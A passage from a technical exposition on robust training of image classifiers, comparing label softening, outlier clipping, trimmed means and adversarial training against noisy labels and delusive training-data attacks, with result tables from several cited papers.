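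Lee and colleagues then tried removing hard pictures or softening their labels. Softening a label means training the network to assign the labelled class a probability below 1. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 at radius 8/255.

| Training data | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| All pictures | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |
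| All, with labels softened equally | 86.96% | 51.99% |
| All, with harder pictures' labels softened more | 87.13% | 54.03% |

Removing the hardest pictures raises robust accuracy by 1.6 points but lowers standard accuracy by 2.5. Softening in proportion to difficulty raises robust accuracy more, by 2.2 points, and leaves standard accuracy almost unchanged. The benefit of removal depends on the radius, and at 2/255, removing the hardest tenth of the pictures slightly lowered robust accuracy.

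In another test, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest pictures. Standard accuracy fell, but robust accuracy hardly changed. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest pictures lowered both.

Removing hard pictures resembles the old practice of rejecting outliers, but softening their labels isn't the same as clipping. If the target probability for a picture is 0.9 instead of 1, and the network gives the labelled class a probability near zero, the picture still has about 90% of its full effect on training. That effect reaches zero once the probability is 0.9, so softening mainly stops the network from becoming too confident. Clipping instead leaves small residuals alone and caps large ones.

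Researchers disagree about whether difficult pictures should get less weight. Wang and colleagues list some methods that give pictures near the decision boundary more weight and others that give them less weight or smaller perturbations.

### Clipped losses and attacks at test time

A clipped loss doesn't protect against perturbed test inputs when the training data contain no unusual observations. In the earlier example of y = x, clipped and ordinary least squares find the same line, so an attacker can do equal damage to both. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, the average of the 10,000 weak features has the wrong sign in 0.13% of inputs. Clipping would reduce the influence of those inputs, and the rest would make the weak features look more reliable. A classifier trained this way would still depend on the weak features and fail under attack.

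A method that ignores wrong labels can still remove one source of vulnerability to attack. Sanyal and colleagues proved that fitting wrong labels exactly can make any classifier easy to attack. Suppose the inputs lie in 100 equally likely balls of radius ρ, each containing one class, and 1% of the training labels are wrong. With about 92,000 training points, there is a 99% chance that every ball contains a wrongly labelled point. An attacker who can move an input by 2ρ can always reach such a point, so robust accuracy is zero. Standard accuracy may still be nearly perfect, because the classifier only has to be wrong at those isolated points.

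On MNIST, error under attack rose sharply as the number of wrong labels increased, while ordinary error rose only slowly. But Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust. According to *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022), realistic labelling mistakes harm robustness less than uniformly random ones.

Results for linear models differ on how harmful it is to fit noisy data. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that, in regression with more parameters than observations, the minimum-norm fit is vulnerable to attack even where its ordinary error is low and the true function is robust. Under suitable conditions, no ridge penalty makes both the ordinary and the adversarial error small. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*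 (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still be nearly optimal on both errors if the perturbations are moderate.

Trimmed means also show the conflict that Lai and Bayraktar found between resisting outliers and resisting small coordinated changes to the training sample. For the ten correct rod measurements, a trimmed mean could drop the lowest and highest values and average the other eight. An attacker who adds 0.1 cm to each of those eight raises the trimmed mean from 10.0 to 10.1 cm, but the plain mean only to 10.08 cm.

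For symmetric data with density f, their best compromise between the two kinds of protection has a ψ whose slope is a constant minus a multiple of 1/f(x), until the slope reaches zero. Influence therefore levels off gradually, instead of abruptly as it does with Huber's clipping.

### When every training input has moved

Adversarial training protects against one kind of contaminated training data, in which an attacker has changed every input slightly but left the labels correct. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) call this a delusive attack in *Better Safe Than Sorry*.

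The argument is short. If the attacker moved an original input x to x̂, and the distance was at most r, then x is one of the points within r of x̂. The worst loss in that neighbourhood is therefore at least the loss at x:

$$L(\theta,x,y)\ \le\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,y).$$

Averaged over all inputs, the adversarial loss on the altered data is an upper bound on the ordinary loss on the original data, and adversarial training minimises this bound.

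Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images for four of them.

| Training pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered | 94.62% | 85.18% |
| Each moved towards a wrong class | 15.70% | 84.18% |
| Each moved towards its own class | 61.35% | 86.74% |
| One misleading pattern added to each class | 9.40% | 86.37% |
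| One random pattern added to each class | 10.12% | 84.57% |

Across all six attacks, test accuracy was between 9.40% and 61.35% with ordinary training and between 82.84% and 86.74% with adversarial training. Adding random noise during training, instead of adversarial perturbations, helped very little. Even the random patterns work as an attack because an ordinary network learns to recognise the pattern instead of the object, and the test pictures don't contain the pattern.

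These results look much like Huber's trade-off. Adversarial training lowers accuracy by 9.4 points when the training data are clean and raises it by up to 77 points when they are not. But the two methods protect against different contamination. The bound doesn't cover wrong labels or inputs that have moved further than r. Huber's method doesn't help against a delusive attack that moves every observation in a class by the same amount, because the clipped estimate moves too. Deleting suspicious pictures doesn't help either, since the attacker may have altered every picture.

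The cost also has a different source, which is the same as in Tsipras and colleagues' model. In Tao and colleagues' Gaussian version, suppose one feature has class centres at ±1 and 40,000 weak features have centres at ±0.01, all with standard deviation 1. The Bayes classifier classifies 98.7% of inputs correctly. If an attacker moves every weak feature in the training data by 0.02 towards the wrong class, the best classifier for the altered data classifies 9.0% of the original inputs correctly. The best robust linear classifier ignores the weak features and classifies 84.1% correctly, whether or not the attacker altered the training data.

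In practice, the best training radius can be smaller than the attacker's. With an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.5, the best training radius was about 0.4 against misleading class-wide patterns, 0.25 against changes made separately to each picture, and 0.1 against random patterns.

### Handling both threats at once

Letting Huber's opponent act at test time doesn't reproduce the cost of adversarial training. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, give the worst-case loss when a share ε of future cases may be anything:

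$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{average loss}+\varepsilon\times\text{largest possible loss}.$$

If the loss has no upper limit, the worst-case loss is infinite for every model and can't be used to choose between them. Chen, Berrett and colleagues therefore confine the contamination to a region that contains most of the data and bound the remaining part separately. If the loss counts mistakes, the largest possible loss is 1 for every classifier. The worst-case error is then (1 − ε) times the standard error, plus ε, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust to contamination, and this protection does not reduce accuracy.

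A method that protects against both contaminated training data and later distribution shifts needs a separate mechanism for each. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) presents such a method for models that depend on a weighted sum of the inputs. In its setting, an opponent can replace a share ε of the training data with arbitrary points, and the test distribution can then differ from the clean one by a limited average distance.

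To handle the shift, the algorithm adds a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Each weight update also needs an average over the clean inputs. A few contaminated points could distort this average, so the algorithm estimates it with a robust-mean routine similar to Diakonikolas and colleagues' filter. The resulting error bound is of order √ε, where ε is the fraction of contaminated points, so cutting the contamination from 4% to 1% halves the bound.

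The problem reduces to ordinary learning from contaminated data when there is no shift, and to distributionally robust optimisation when there is no contamination. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas also warn that some distributionally robust objectives give extreme observations more weight, so protecting against a later shift can make contaminated training data more harmful.
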